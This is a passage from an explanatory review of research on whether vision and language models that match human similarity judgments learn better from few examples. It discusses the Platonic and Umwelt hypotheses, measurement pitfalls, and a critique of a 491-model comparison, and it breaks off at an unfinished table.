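Unlike in the vision models, human-likeness rose with capability here. Its correlation with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult problems, was 0.74, and with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 0.71. Yet some open models matched people better than GPT-5.4 did, despite much lower benchmark scores, and fastText, a far smaller and older set of word representations, also matched people notably well. Broad knowledge of concepts probably contributes to both capability and human-likeness, but these exceptions suggest that a model can gain a lot of one without the other. Studdiford and colleagues note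 that their evidence is only correlational.

### One picture of the world

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the most general argument for a shared cause. It proposes that capable models of every kind converge on the same statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, pictures and texts are the shadows, and a good enough model infers the reality that produces them.

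Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. The more tasks a model has to do, the fewer representations can serve them all. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And neural networks tend towards simple solutions, which makes peculiar ones less likely.

They also derive what the shared representation would be for one family of models. A contrastive learner is trained to tell things that occur together from things paired at random. In an idealised world, the best such learner gives two things a and b a similarity equal to their pointwise mutual information, up to a constant:

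f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

Here f(a) is the representation of a, the dot is the dot product, P(a) is how often a occurs, and P(a, b) is how often a and b occur together. Suppose lemons appear in 1% of photographs and oranges in 2%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.02%. If they actually appear together in 0.2%, the ratio is 10 and its logarithm is 2.3. The logarithm is negative for a lemon and a tennis ball, which appear together less often than they would by chance.

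The formula uses only the frequencies, so a model of pictures and a model of text should arrive at the same similarities if every picture corresponds to exactly one text and vice versa. Real captions leave a lot out, so the proof holds only approximately at best. But Huh and colleagues found the expected pattern for colours. They derived one layout from how often colours occur together in photographs and others from language models, and all roughly matched how people perceive colours.

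People learn about the same world as AI models and face similar tasks, so the hypothesis suggests that both should end up near the same representation. A capable model would then resemble people because both reflect the world, and it would learn quickly for the same reason. Matching human judgments could at most help a weak model reach sooner the representation it would have learned from more data. Where those judgments depart from the statistics of the world, matching them might even do harm.

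There is some evidence for convergence, but it is limited. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks shared more nearest neighbours with one another than weak models did. Better language models also agreed more with vision models, but only up to 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also note that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could produce convergence on human-like representations even if other good ones exist.

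Some of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that two unrelated representations can get a positive similarity score, and that this score rises with the number of dimensions. Reporting only the best match among many layers inflates it further. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions to measure the score produced by chance. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its centred kernel alignment with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by shared nearest neighbours. They conclude that models converge on which things are neighbours but not on the overall layout.

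Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute the claim about the overall layout. They show that the drop can come from applying the correction to a maximum over many layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, larger language models still tended to agree more with vision models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) suggests that models agree much more on how things are related, both nearby and across the whole space, than on exact distances. Its evidence for global agreement is a tree of short links that joins all the items. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models shared were between nearest neighbours, so the tree adds little evidence of global agreement.

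The dispute matters for few-shot learning because Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues attribute the benefit to the broad organisation of human representations, such as how far animals are from tools. If models converge only on which items are closest to each other, ordinary training won't supply that organisation, but human judgments could still add it.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) used 50 dimensions to describe the similarities in each of 162 vision models, then checked which dimensions recurred in other models. The most widely shared dimensions mostly grouped pictures by things people can name, such as animals or food, while raters couldn't interpret 78% of the least shared. Models with more of the shared dimensions also predicted people's odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76. The shared dimensions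 became more common in eight of nine models after further training on human judgments, which fits the idea that human judgments are a shortcut to the representations models converge on.

But Mahner and colleagues could not identify why some models had more of the shared dimensions than others. Architecture, size and amount of data did not explain it, and the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was −0.04. In one set of networks that differed only in their training task, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most shared dimensions, and one trained to remove noise from pictures had the fewest. Some of the apparent convergence may therefore come from training models on tasks people care about, rather than from the structure of the world.

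### Learning how to learn

Those results concern data and objectives in general. In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) tested whether having to learn quickly makes a system's representations more human-like. Meta-learning means training a system on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones.

The researchers needed thousands of meaningful tasks, and they derived them from CLIP with a sparse autoencoder. This network breaks CLIP's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active for any one picture. The features often correspond to recognisable groups, such as fabric items or small animals. Each feature defined a task, which was to predict whether and how strongly a picture activates it. This gave 7,251 training tasks.

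Each training episode used a sequence of 120 pictures and a single task, which the system was not told. For each picture, the system received an existing vision model's representation of it and the correct answer for the previous picture, then had to predict the answer for the current one. At first it could only guess, so it could do well only by working out the rule from a few answers.

The researchers kept the vision model fixed and trained only two parts that came after it: a linear projection, which reweights and mixes the numbers in the representation, and a small transformer, which made the predictions. They then set the transformer aside and kept the projection, so they could compare each picture's representation before and after the projection with no learning during the test.

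They repeated this with four vision models. For all four, the projected representations predicted people's responses better than the originals did, both on THINGS triplets and in the dinosaur task. The projected representations also did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a second set of triplets. In the value task, two of the models improved, while CLIP and SigLIP2 showed no clear difference. The projected representations also better predicted activity in the brain areas that respond to faces, bodies, objects and scenes, though the data came from only three people. They separated animals, plants and food more sharply from manufactured things, as human judgments do.

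To test whether exposure to so many meaningful tasks could produce these gains without any need to learn quickly, the researchers trained a projection on the same tasks but gave each task its own permanent output, so the system never had to work out which task it faced. The result was less human-like in most comparisons. A plausible reason is that a system that must judge a new picture by a few earlier answers benefits from having small animals close together, while a permanent output can pick them out from any layout in which some direction separates them from everything else.

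The control makes this good evidence that pressure to learn quickly can cause alignment. The tasks, pictures and vision models were the same in both conditions, so differences in data can't explain the result. Demircan and colleagues go further and conclude that the flexibility of human representations is not a by-product of scale or training data. This conclusion is harder to accept, because the tasks came from CLIP. Nobody gave the system human similarity judgments, but CLIP had learned from human captions, so the tasks already reflected human categories.

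The choice of tasks mattered. Tasks based on CLIP's raw activations, or on lower-level features such as textures, generally matched human behaviour less well. The researchers infer that tasks must be both high-level and neatly separated from one another. But those two sets contained only 768 and 499 training tasks, so a lack of variety could also explain the difference.

Even if quick learning causes alignment, alignment may be more than a by-product. Training keeps what reduces errors, and the system learned new tasks more accurately with the projection than without it. Training for quick learning may lead to a human-like layout because that layout helps the system learn quickly, as Sucholutsky and Griffiths would expect. Or the projection may have helped for another reason, such as tighter clusters for each class, with the resemblance to people only a side effect. The experiment doesn't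 distinguish between these possibilities.

### Why a shared cause doesn't settle the matter

People who think alignment helps can accept nearly all of this evidence. Varied data may make a model more human-like, and the human-like layout may be part of how that data improves few-shot learning, just as exercise lowers blood pressure partly through weight loss. The weak link between alignment and accuracy in vision models even supports their case, since it means that alignment is not the same as capability.

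Comparing trained models can't show which of these accounts is right. Correcting for accuracy rules out one rival explanation, but other, unmeasured causes may remain. A better test is to move a trained model's representations closer to people's and see whether it then learns from fewer examples.

The 2023 study by Demircan and colleagues gives an early hint of how such tests can turn out. It included models that other researchers had made more human-like by three different methods. None of the methods consistently improved predictions of people's choices, but two raised average accuracy on the learning tasks. One of those two used the THINGS judgments, which were also the source of the tasks' rules, so its gain may not carry over to other tasks.

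A gain in accuracy alone would not show that resemblance to people was the reason, because any further training might help. The test also needs a comparison model that gets the same extra training but with similarities that don't come from people.

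## The case that the benefit depends on the task and on which human trait is matched

A third view is that a model can resemble people in several largely separate ways, each of which helps with some tasks and not others. For example, a model should notice a slight blur, as people do, when it judges the quality of photographs, but ignore the blur when it sorts them into animals and tools. The two earlier views instead treat human-likeness as one quantity, which either improves learning or accompanies whatever does improve it.

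### Kinds of human-likeness

Researchers test at least five kinds of resemblance between vision models and people.

| Kind of resemblance | A question that tests it |
|---|---|
| Low-level perceptual similarity | Which of two damaged copies looks closer to the original? |
| Coarse semantic similarity | Is a buffalo more like a spider or more like grass? |
| Fine semantic similarity | How alike are these two species of butterfly? |
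| Attention to the same regions | Which parts of the picture show that it is a dog? |
| Errors on the same items | What is this silhouette? |

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) separates coarse similarity, which concerns broad categories, from fine similarity, which concerns differences within a category. The odd-one-out choices in THINGS mostly test coarse similarity, because three objects drawn at random rarely belong to the same category.

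Error consistency, or κ (kappa), is a common measure of shared errors. It compares how often a model and a person are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance. Suppose each classifies 80% of pictures correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A κ of 1 would mean they fail on exactly the same pictures.

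A model can make the same errors as people without sharing their representations. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* explains that behaviour depends on both a representation and the rule that turns it into an answer.

These kinds of resemblance are only loosely related. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared 80 vision models on 69 measures of resemblance to human or animal vision and found an average correlation between measures of only 0.198. In a smaller comparison of 42 models, odd-one-out agreement correlated more with activity in V1, an early visual area of the brain, than with other measures of behaviour. Attention to the same regions as people didn't correlate significantly with any other measure, although the strict significance threshold could hide weaker links.

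Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, found a similar pattern among 45 newer models. They gave the models four tasks that show how people group what they see, such as picking the odd colour out of three or recognising an object from its silhouette. The models' rankings on different tasks had correlations of 0.15 to 0.62. Among the image encoders, DINOv2 was the most human-like on colours but average on THINGS objects, while CLIP was the most human-like on objects but unremarkable on colours. Some of the disagreement between tasks comes from noise in small tests, such as the silhouette task, which had only 80 images.

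Closely related measures agree better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between two tests of which visual features people rely on, and notes that such tests agreed more when the comparison included models trained to use the same features as people.

The same model can agree with people more on some kinds of material than on others. In *Aligned Machine* (2026), models that handle both images and text agreed with people on 58.5–63.5% of comparisons between images, but on only 51.5–56.1% of comparisons between an image and a text. Agreement was lowest for comparisons between texts, where some models fell below 50%.

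In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) tested how the training objective affects different kinds of resemblance to people. They trained 11 versions of the same network on different mixtures of two objectives, naming what is in an image and learning which images are likely to occur, with the weight on the second ranging from 0 to 1. The image regions the network relied on were most similar to those people rely on at a weight of about 0.3. Its errors and its judgments of distorted patches were most human-like at 0.5 to 0.6, and its uncertainty about ambiguous images at 0.8.

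No single mixture was best for every trait, but a mixture always did better than either objective alone, so the traits aren't fully independent. Some of the variation in the best mixture may also come from the training data, since the networks tested on uncertainty were trained on CIFAR-10's small images, and those tested on image regions were trained on ImageNet.

The kind of resemblance also seems to matter for working with people. Colin and colleagues asked people to predict where a model would detect a particular feature in a new image. Across six models, people did better when the model's coarse similarities matched the THINGS judgments (a correlation of 0.84). Their performance was not clearly related to whether the model attended to the same regions as people (0.14) or matched fine similarities in the NIGHTS dataset (−0.41). Six models are too few to settle the question, but the result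 fits the conclusion of Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues that the few-shot benefit comes from the broad organisation of human representations.

### Better classifiers that match people less well

Improving a classifier often makes its low-level perception less human-like, which suggests that human-likeness is not a general good. Kumar and Cubuk (2022), in *Do Modern ImageNet Classifiers Accurately Predict Perceptual Similarity?*, used BAPPS, a collection of image patches with human judgments of which distorted copy looks closer to the original. They scored how well distances in each network's representations matched those judgments. As ImageNet accuracy rose, the score rose and then fell, peaking in networks that classified only 20–40% of ImageNet pictures correctly.

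A 200-layer network scored 67.6 when fully trained and 69.5 when training stopped early. A six-layer network scored 69.1 with full training. For two vision transformers, a newer type of network, the best widths were 6% and 12% of the usual width. These score differences are small compared with the gap between all the networks and the human ceiling for this kind of choice, which Chang Ortega and colleagues put at 83%.

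Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, drew on a public collection of more than 50,000 trained vision transformers to find which training choices matter. They tested models on 3,000 distorted images, made by applying 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths to 25 photographs. For each image, they compared people's quality ratings with the distance between the model's representations of the distorted image and the original.

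Larger models matched people less well, as did models that had seen each training image more times. Stronger data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) also reduced the match. Increasing the number of different images from 1.3 million to 13 million made little difference when the total number of images seen stayed the same.

The effect of augmentation suggests that being less sensitive to distortion could help a model classify images but make it a worse judge of their quality. A classifier that has to give a picture and its altered copy the same label benefits from representing them alike, but people asked about image quality pay attention to those alterations. This may be only part of the explanation, and Kumar and Cubuk consider the exact cause a mystery.

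Distortions can't explain a similar trade-off between a model's accuracy and how closely it matches the way brains tell categories apart. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) used recordings from two macaque monkeys looking at 3,200 pictures from eight categories. For each pair of categories, such as cars and chairs, they found the direction that best separated the two in a monkey's brain activity, and did the same for each model. They checked whether the same pictures fell near the boundary for both the monkey and the model. The correlation was 0.57 between the two monkeys but averaged 0.29 between a monkey and a model. Among 43 models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy matched the monkeys less well (correlation −0.70). Two monkeys are a small sample, and monkeys may differ from people.

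Whether accuracy and resemblance conflict therefore depends on which resemblance is in question.

| Resemblance | How it varies with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judgments of distorted patches | Rises, then falls once ImageNet accuracy passes 20–40% |
| Odd-one-out choices on THINGS | Almost unrelated to ImageNet accuracy (correlation of 0.10) |
| Errors on silhouettes | Rises weakly with accuracy on the silhouettes (rank correlation of 0.38) |
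| Category decisions in monkeys' brains | Falls as ImageNet accuracy rises (correlation of −0.70) |

Some conflict between accuracy and shared errors is unavoidable, because a model that makes no mistakes can't share people's mistakes. If a person is right on 80% of pictures and a model is right on all of them, they agree on 80%, which is the agreement expected by chance, so κ is 0. In the study by Athreya and Malladi, 34 of the 45 models recognised silhouettes more accurately than people did, but only four of them were as consistent with people as people were with each other.

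This evidence refutes the idea that making a model more human-like in any respect will also make it more capable. Coarse similarity may still help a model learn from few examples.

### Where people are the wrong model

People chose the classes in collections of everyday photographs, but protein folding doesn't depend on human categories. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and two chains can differ in most of their amino acids and still fold into nearly the same shape, as myoglobin and the chains of haemoglobin do. In drug design, molecules that look almost identical can have very different effects. Methanol and ethanol are both clear liquids, and their molecules differ by only one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms, but a small dose of methanol can blind a person. A model that arranged proteins or molecules by how alike they seem to people would often group the wrong ones, so for these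 tasks its representations need to match natural structure instead of human judgments of similarity.

As shown earlier, when people's similarities fit the labels well, the geometry of kernel alignment guarantees that a model close to people also fits the labels to some minimum degree. When people's similarities fit the labels badly, the same geometry sets a maximum. Suppose people's similarities have an alignment of only 0.3 with the labels, which is an angle of about 73°. A model whose alignment with people is 0.9 is about 26° from them, so it is at least 47° from the labels, and its alignment with the labels can't exceed 0.69. A model that matched people perfectly would have an alignment of only 0.3 with the labels. A linear probe could correct for much of this with enough labels, but a few-shot learner has few.

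The benefit also depends on which people the model resembles. The alchemist and the chemist in the example are both human, but only the chemist groups metals in a way that predicts how they react. For a scientific task, experts' similarity judgments might therefore help where those of online workers would not. They can help only as far as the experts have already discovered the relevant structure.

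Human judgments also contain biases. Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that a human-like model can reproduce people's errors and overconfident interpretations, and is not guaranteed to be fair or safe. The generalisation that helps a model learn from few examples could also spread these biases. Suppose raters judge photographs of people to be similar mainly when the people are of the same sex, and a model copies those judgments. After seeing one photograph of a female nurse, the model would tend to apply the label "nurse" to other women and withhold it from men.

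Some kinds of joint work go better when the model's errors differ from people's. Suppose a doctor and a model each miss 10% of the tumours in a set of scans. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 1%. If they miss the same tumours, the model finds none that the doctor missed. A model that is easier for the doctor to understand could therefore be less useful as a second reader if it also shares the doctor's errors.

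### Why one alignment score can mislead

Resemblance is hard to measure even when researchers know which kind they want. They often fit a linear map from a model's representations to human choices before scoring the model. For a representation of 768 numbers, a full map has 589,824 adjustable weights, enough to hide large differences between models.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the model that scores best after such a fit is the right one. Nobody knows the right model of people, so they used models in people's place. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million THINGS choices and used each fitted model to generate artificial choices as noisy as people's. They then fitted all 20 original models to each set of artificial choices and checked whether the model that had generated the set scored best.

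With 100,000 choices to fit, the comparison correctly identified the model that had generated them less than half the time. With 4.2 million, it was still correct less than 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The mistakes were systematic, because the comparison repeatedly picked one version of CLIP when other models had generated the choices. Limiting the map to fewer weights made the right model easier to identify, but all the models then predicted people's choices less well.

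Conclusions about which models are most human-like are weaker when they rest on scores measured after fitting a model's representation to human choices. This includes the high scores of models trained on captioned pictures. A fitted score mainly shows what someone with millions of human choices could extract from a representation. Few-shot learning probably depends more on how the representation is already arranged, because a handful of labels is too little data to correct it as much.

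Another problem is that a model's score can depend on how the test images are prepared. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images for a large CLIP model without retraining it. Blurring acts as a low-pass filter, removing fine detail and keeping broad shapes.

| | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
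| Model, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Model, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Researchers measure shape bias with images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. Blurring raised the model's shape bias and lowered its accuracy, both to human levels.

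Wolff and colleagues point out that people in this test saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, and that the eye and early visual system filter out fine detail in such brief glimpses. The blurred images were therefore closer to what people had seen, and much of the apparent difference between the model and people came from unequal viewing conditions. Blurring the images also improved alignment without adding any knowledge to the model, and it reduced accuracy, so a higher alignment score doesn't by itself mean a better model.

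The researchers think the conflict isn't limited to this test, because a model that is more accurate than people must use features that people don't. They calculated that the highest possible κ on their distorted pictures is 0.674, which requires an accuracy of 0.67. Any more accurate model must match people's errors less well.

People's similarity judgments also change with context, while most models give each picture one fixed representation. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* illustrates this with pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context picks the dog as the odd one out, because the canoe and the cart are both vehicles. When people saw the three pictures along with one of a deer, they picked the canoe, because the other two pictures both contain animals.

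The researchers trained a small network to adjust the similarities based on the context picture. For DINOv2, accuracy in predicting people's choices rose to 65.7%, from 59.0% for a version trained on the same choices without context. For a version of DINOv2 that other training had already made more human-like, accuracy rose from 59.8% to 68.7%, so that earlier training hadn't given the model the flexibility to adjust to context.

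The test's design probably inflates the gain. In the original experiment, people chose the two pictures most similar to a central one. The researchers turned each answer into triplets by adding a picture the person had not chosen and counting it as the odd one out. A model that is given the central picture can therefore often find the answer by picking the one least like it, without changing how it compares the other two.

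Averages across people also hide individual differences. *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments* (Chong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used data from eight people who had each arranged the same 100 images by similarity. DreamSim, a model trained on many people's judgments, correlated with each person's arrangement at only 0.245 on average. Reweighting its 1,792 features separately for each person raised the average correlation to 0.314 on images left out of the fitting, and the correlation rose for all eight people.

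They also used the two kinds of judgment to adjust models that predict each person's brain activity. The average judgments brought these models closer to each person's view of the images, but only the personalised judgments captured which people saw the images alike. Eight people is a small sample, but the result matters for the claim about working with people because a model usually works with one person at a time.

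### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why AI representations should only partly resemble human ones. Their theory competes with the Platonic view that capable systems converge on one representation of reality. Biologists use the German word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular species perceives it. A bee can't see red, for example, but it can see ultraviolet light, which reveals markings on flowers that are invisible to people.

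The hypothesis is that a system's representations depend on the constraints under which it develops, such as its surroundings, senses, goals and energy supply. Two systems represent things alike where their constraints overlap and differently where they don't. For an AI model, the constraints include its training data, architecture and objective. Bosch and colleagues give the example of two networks, one trained to recognise dog breeds and the other to detect tumours. They respond to different image features, and neither has a better model of the world.

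The theories disagree most about why systems' representations differ. If every good system approaches the same representation, the remaining differences should be errors or noise, and should shrink as systems improve. On the Umwelt view, many of them are useful adaptations that will persist. The differences that Bosch and colleagues cite are too systematic to be noise. They include differences between species, such as echolocation in bats, differences between people, such as the brain regions that develop with learning to read, and the greater reliance of standard vision models on texture compared with people.

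They attribute the resemblance between models and people to the narrow range of models that researchers have compared. People took the training photographs, named the categories and designed the architectures, so the models share much of the human Umwelt, the world as people experience it. If so, models trained on very different material should resemble people less. Experiments by Raugel and colleagues, in which the type of training image affected how well a model matched the human brain, fit this prediction.

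The hypothesis is hard to refute, however. Bosch and colleagues accept that all systems may share some representations, which they would attribute to shared constraints. A defender of convergence could also reply that bees and bats differ from people because they have small brains and limited senses, and that a large enough model trained on every kind of data would represent everything that bees, bats and people perceive. Bosch and colleagues expect that even such a model would need a way to select what matters for the task. If so, the best selection would still have to be worked out for each task.

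The hypothesis implies that human-like representations help few-shot learning to the extent that the task belongs to the human Umwelt, the world as people perceive and act in it. They should therefore help more with recognising furniture than with predicting how a molecule binds to a protein, which mostly falls outside that world.

### The reply: a narrower claim

People who think alignment helps can accept most of these objections if they limit their claim to tasks that people define. Sucholutsky and Griffiths made their argument conditional on how accurately people represent the world, and they found a weaker link between alignment and few-shot learning on images of digits. Tasks that people define include much of what people want AI systems to do, such as finding a photograph, following an instruction about household objects or sorting documents by topic. Protein folding limits how widely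 the claim applies, but it isn't evidence against the claim for these tasks.

The other part of the reply is that researchers should measure alignment on material close to the task. Nobody should expect judgments of blurred patches to predict how well a model learns new animals. Based on their results, Athreya and Malladi similarly recommend judging human-likeness task by task. On this view, the low correlations between measures show only that some measures are irrelevant to a given task.

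Limiting the claim to particular tasks and human traits makes it more plausible, but can also make it trivial. If researchers measure alignment by asking people to sort items into the same classes the model must later learn, a high score shows little more than that the representation already fits the labels. To avoid this, they need human judgments about different items from the same domain, collected before anyone chooses the labels. If the narrower claim is right, a model's match to human similarity ratings of familiar animals, for example, should predict how quickly it learns unfamiliar ones better than its match to ratings of furniture or judgments of distorted patches. If all of these predicted learning equally well, general capability would be a more likely explanation than a match with any particular human trait.

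## What a comparison of 491 vision models shows

Human-like models might learn from fewer examples only because they are better models overall. To test this, Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured how closely each of 491 vision models matched people's similarity ratings and how well it learned new classes from a few labeled examples. They then checked whether the two measures were related among models with similar ImageNet accuracy. No other study appears to have tested the link on so many models.

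### How the experiment worked

The models came from PyTorch Image Models, a public library of trained networks, and ranged from small networks designed for phones to large transformers. All had learned to sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The researchers used human ratings that Peterson and colleagues had collected for six picture sets. They scored each model by Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation and triplet agreement, and averaged each score over the sets.

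Five of those sets each contain a single category, such as fruits or furniture. A model's score therefore depends mostly on comparisons within a category, such as whether it places a lemon nearer to an orange than to a banana, and much less on whether it separates fruit from furniture. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues attribute the few-shot benefit to this broader organisation of categories, which the experiment hardly measured.

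The main learning test used the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-100, with 1, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 labelled pictures per class. Besides logistic regression, the researchers tried two small neural networks as classifiers, one with one hidden layer and one with two. They dropped a random 80% of each network's inputs at each training step, which discourages memorising the few examples.

They also tested learning on two less similar collections, FMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and MNIST (handwritten digits). Finally, they looked up how well each model recognised familiar classes in unfamiliar forms. ImageNet-A contains ordinary photographs that most models misclassify, ImageNet-R has paintings, toys and statues, and ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white drawings.

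### The most, least and averagely aligned models

The plain correlations between alignment and few-shot learning were weak, though mostly statistically significant. The researchers also compared the five most aligned models, the five least aligned and the five closest to the average. The most aligned group did best, but the least aligned group did better than the group near the average. The three groups ranked in the same order in the tests with unfamiliar pictures. The table gives the share of pictures that each group classified correctly, with the groups chosen by Pearson alignment.

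| Test pictures | Five most aligned | Five nearest the average | Five least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.93% | 10.26% | 30.89% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.57% | 39.16% | 51.33% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.06% | 26.90% | 38.11% |

Choosing the groups by triplet agreement gave the same order but smaller gaps. On ImageNet-A, for example, the shares were then 44.56%, 18.35% and 29.99%.

To look for a U across all 491 models, the researchers converted each alignment score x into

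z² = ((x − μ) / σ)²

where μ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation. With an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, models that score 0.3 and 0.7 both get a z² of 4, and a model that scores 0.5 gets 0. A positive correlation between z² and learning means that unusual models, in either direction, tend to learn better than average ones.

That correlation was positive and significant. According to Sucholutsky and Griffiths, alignment can predict about 20% of the variance in one-shot learning (a correlation of about 0.45) when the pictures to be learned are similar to those people judged. The link was weaker for clothing and weaker still for digits. They conclude that alignment best predicts learning on material similar to that used to measure alignment.

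Some poorly aligned models seem to have learned unusually well. The positive correlation between learning and z² doesn't prove this, because it would also appear if learning were flat below average alignment and rose above it. But in that case the plain alignment score would predict learning better than z². If scores follow a bell curve and there is no noise, the plain score's correlation with learning would be 0.86, against 0.48 for z². The plain correlations were in fact weak, and the five least aligned models learned better than the five of average alignment.

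### Correcting for ImageNet accuracy

ImageNet accuracy is an obvious rival explanation. In the supplement, its correlation with one-shot learning is 0.68 (listed there for CIFAR-10, although the experiment used CIFAR-100). To allow for this, Sucholutsky and Griffiths used partial correlation, which measures whether two quantities still go together after one subtracts what a third predicts about each of them. For alignment x, learning y and accuracy a, the formula is:

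r(xy·a) = (r(xy) − r(xa) r(ya)) / √((1 − r(xa)²)(1 − r(ya)²))

Suppose alignment has a correlation of 0.5 with learning and 0.4 with accuracy, and accuracy has its actual correlation of 0.68 with learning. Accuracy alone would produce a correlation of 0.4 × 0.68, or 0.27, between alignment and learning. Subtracting this from 0.5 leaves 0.23, and dividing by 0.67 gives a partial correlation of 0.34. In this example, controlling for accuracy reduces the correlation by about a third. If the original correlation had been 0.27, the partial correlation would have been about zero.

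The real link also remained after the correction for ImageNet accuracy, so accuracy doesn't fully explain it. But the correction makes the headline figure of 20% less impressive. Accuracy accounts for about 46% of the variance in one-shot learning (0.68 squared). If the 20% comes from corrected correlations, as the paper's methods imply, it is a share of the remaining 54%, or about 11% of the total.

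Accuracy on ImageNet is also only a rough measure of general ability. Two models can both classify 85% of ImageNet correctly, but if one was trained on a million pictures and the other on hundreds of millions, the second may well learn new classes faster. Suppose a model's general ability has a correlation of 0.8 with its accuracy, 0.8 with its few-shot learning and 0.5 with its alignment, and nothing else connects the three. Alignment then has no effect on few-shot learning, but the partial correlation between them, after correcting for accuracy, is still 0.20, because accuracy captures only part of general ability.

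Holding accuracy constant could also understate the benefit of human-like representations. If these representations help a model classify ImageNet, some of their benefit comes from higher accuracy, and the correction leaves that part out.

The comparison of groups of five uses raw scores, without this correction. ImageNet accuracy has a weak U-shaped relationship with alignment, and its correlations with accuracy on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are between 0.81 and 0.86, so the average group may do badly on those three tests largely because it contains weaker classifiers. Across all 491 models, the correlations between z² and accuracy on the three tests were only 0.17 to 0.24 when alignment was measured by Pearson correlation, so alignment explained 3–6% of the variance.

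The average group's very low score on ImageNet-A may have another cause. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one network, ResNet-50, got wrong, which puts similar networks at a disadvantage. Sucholutsky and Griffiths noticed this kind of effect in a relabelled version of ImageNet. Models with average alignment gained most from the new labels, probably because older models of that kind had helped select the pictures to relabel.

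### Where the curve turns

The theorem behind the experiment predicts that models learn worst when their triplet agreement with people is 50%, which is chance. The z² score instead puts the bottom of the curve at the average model's level of agreement, so the U shape in the data supports the theorem only if that average is close to 50%.

In the supplement, Sucholutsky and Griffiths describe older, weaker models as having "alignment near 0.5" without naming the measure. If they mean triplet agreement, those models are at chance and the theorem fits well. But the supplement's plot of alignment uses Pearson correlation, and a correlation of 0.5 is far above chance. It corresponds to agreement on about two-thirds of triplets if the similarities roughly follow a bell curve.

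The average network also probably reflects some of the similarities people see between things, because it was trained on labels that people chose. In the study by Mahner and colleagues, nine vision models that nobody had deliberately made more human-like picked the same odd one out as people on 48% of triplets, compared with 33% for guessing.

If models with average alignment agree with people on two-thirds of triplets, the theorem gives the wrong prediction for the least aligned models. In the theorem, learning speed depends on how far agreement is from 50%, so a less aligned model could learn faster than the average one only by reversing people's answers on more than two-thirds of triplets. A model with 55% agreement should need about 11 times as many answers as one with 67%.

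So the least aligned models probably learned well for a reason the theorem doesn't cover. They may contain the information people use, encoded so that a trained classifier can extract it even though distances between representations don't reflect it. They may also have been trained better.

### Relatives in the sample

Training may explain the best-known outliers. BEiT is a transformer that first learns by filling in hidden patches of pictures, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths report that all the BEiT models had very low alignment but high few-shot performance. Their list includes four BEiT models, which could be most of the five least aligned models. If so, the left arm of the U in the group comparison would largely reflect a single design. The BEiT models in the library had also trained on ImageNet-22k, a much larger collection than the usual 1,000-class set, which could explain their quick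 learning whether or not their representations are human-like.

Many of the models are related, including 24 versions of EfficientNet that combine eight sizes with three training methods. Almost all MobileNets had low-to-medium alignment and learned poorly, while almost all NFNets had high alignment and learned moderately well or better. Because models in the same family resemble one another, the 491 models provide less evidence than 491 independent ones would.

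With 491 independent models, a correlation of about 0.09 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the sample were equivalent to only 50 independent models, the threshold would be about 0.28. The one-shot correlation of about 0.45 would exceed that, but none of the z² correlations with accuracy on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch would. The 50 is only an illustration, since nobody has worked out the real figure.

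Comparisons within a family are more informative, because relatives differ in fewer ways. Sucholutsky and Griffiths describe several, though informally.

| Change to the model | Alignment | Few-shot learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation (learning from another model's outputs) | Rises | Rises |
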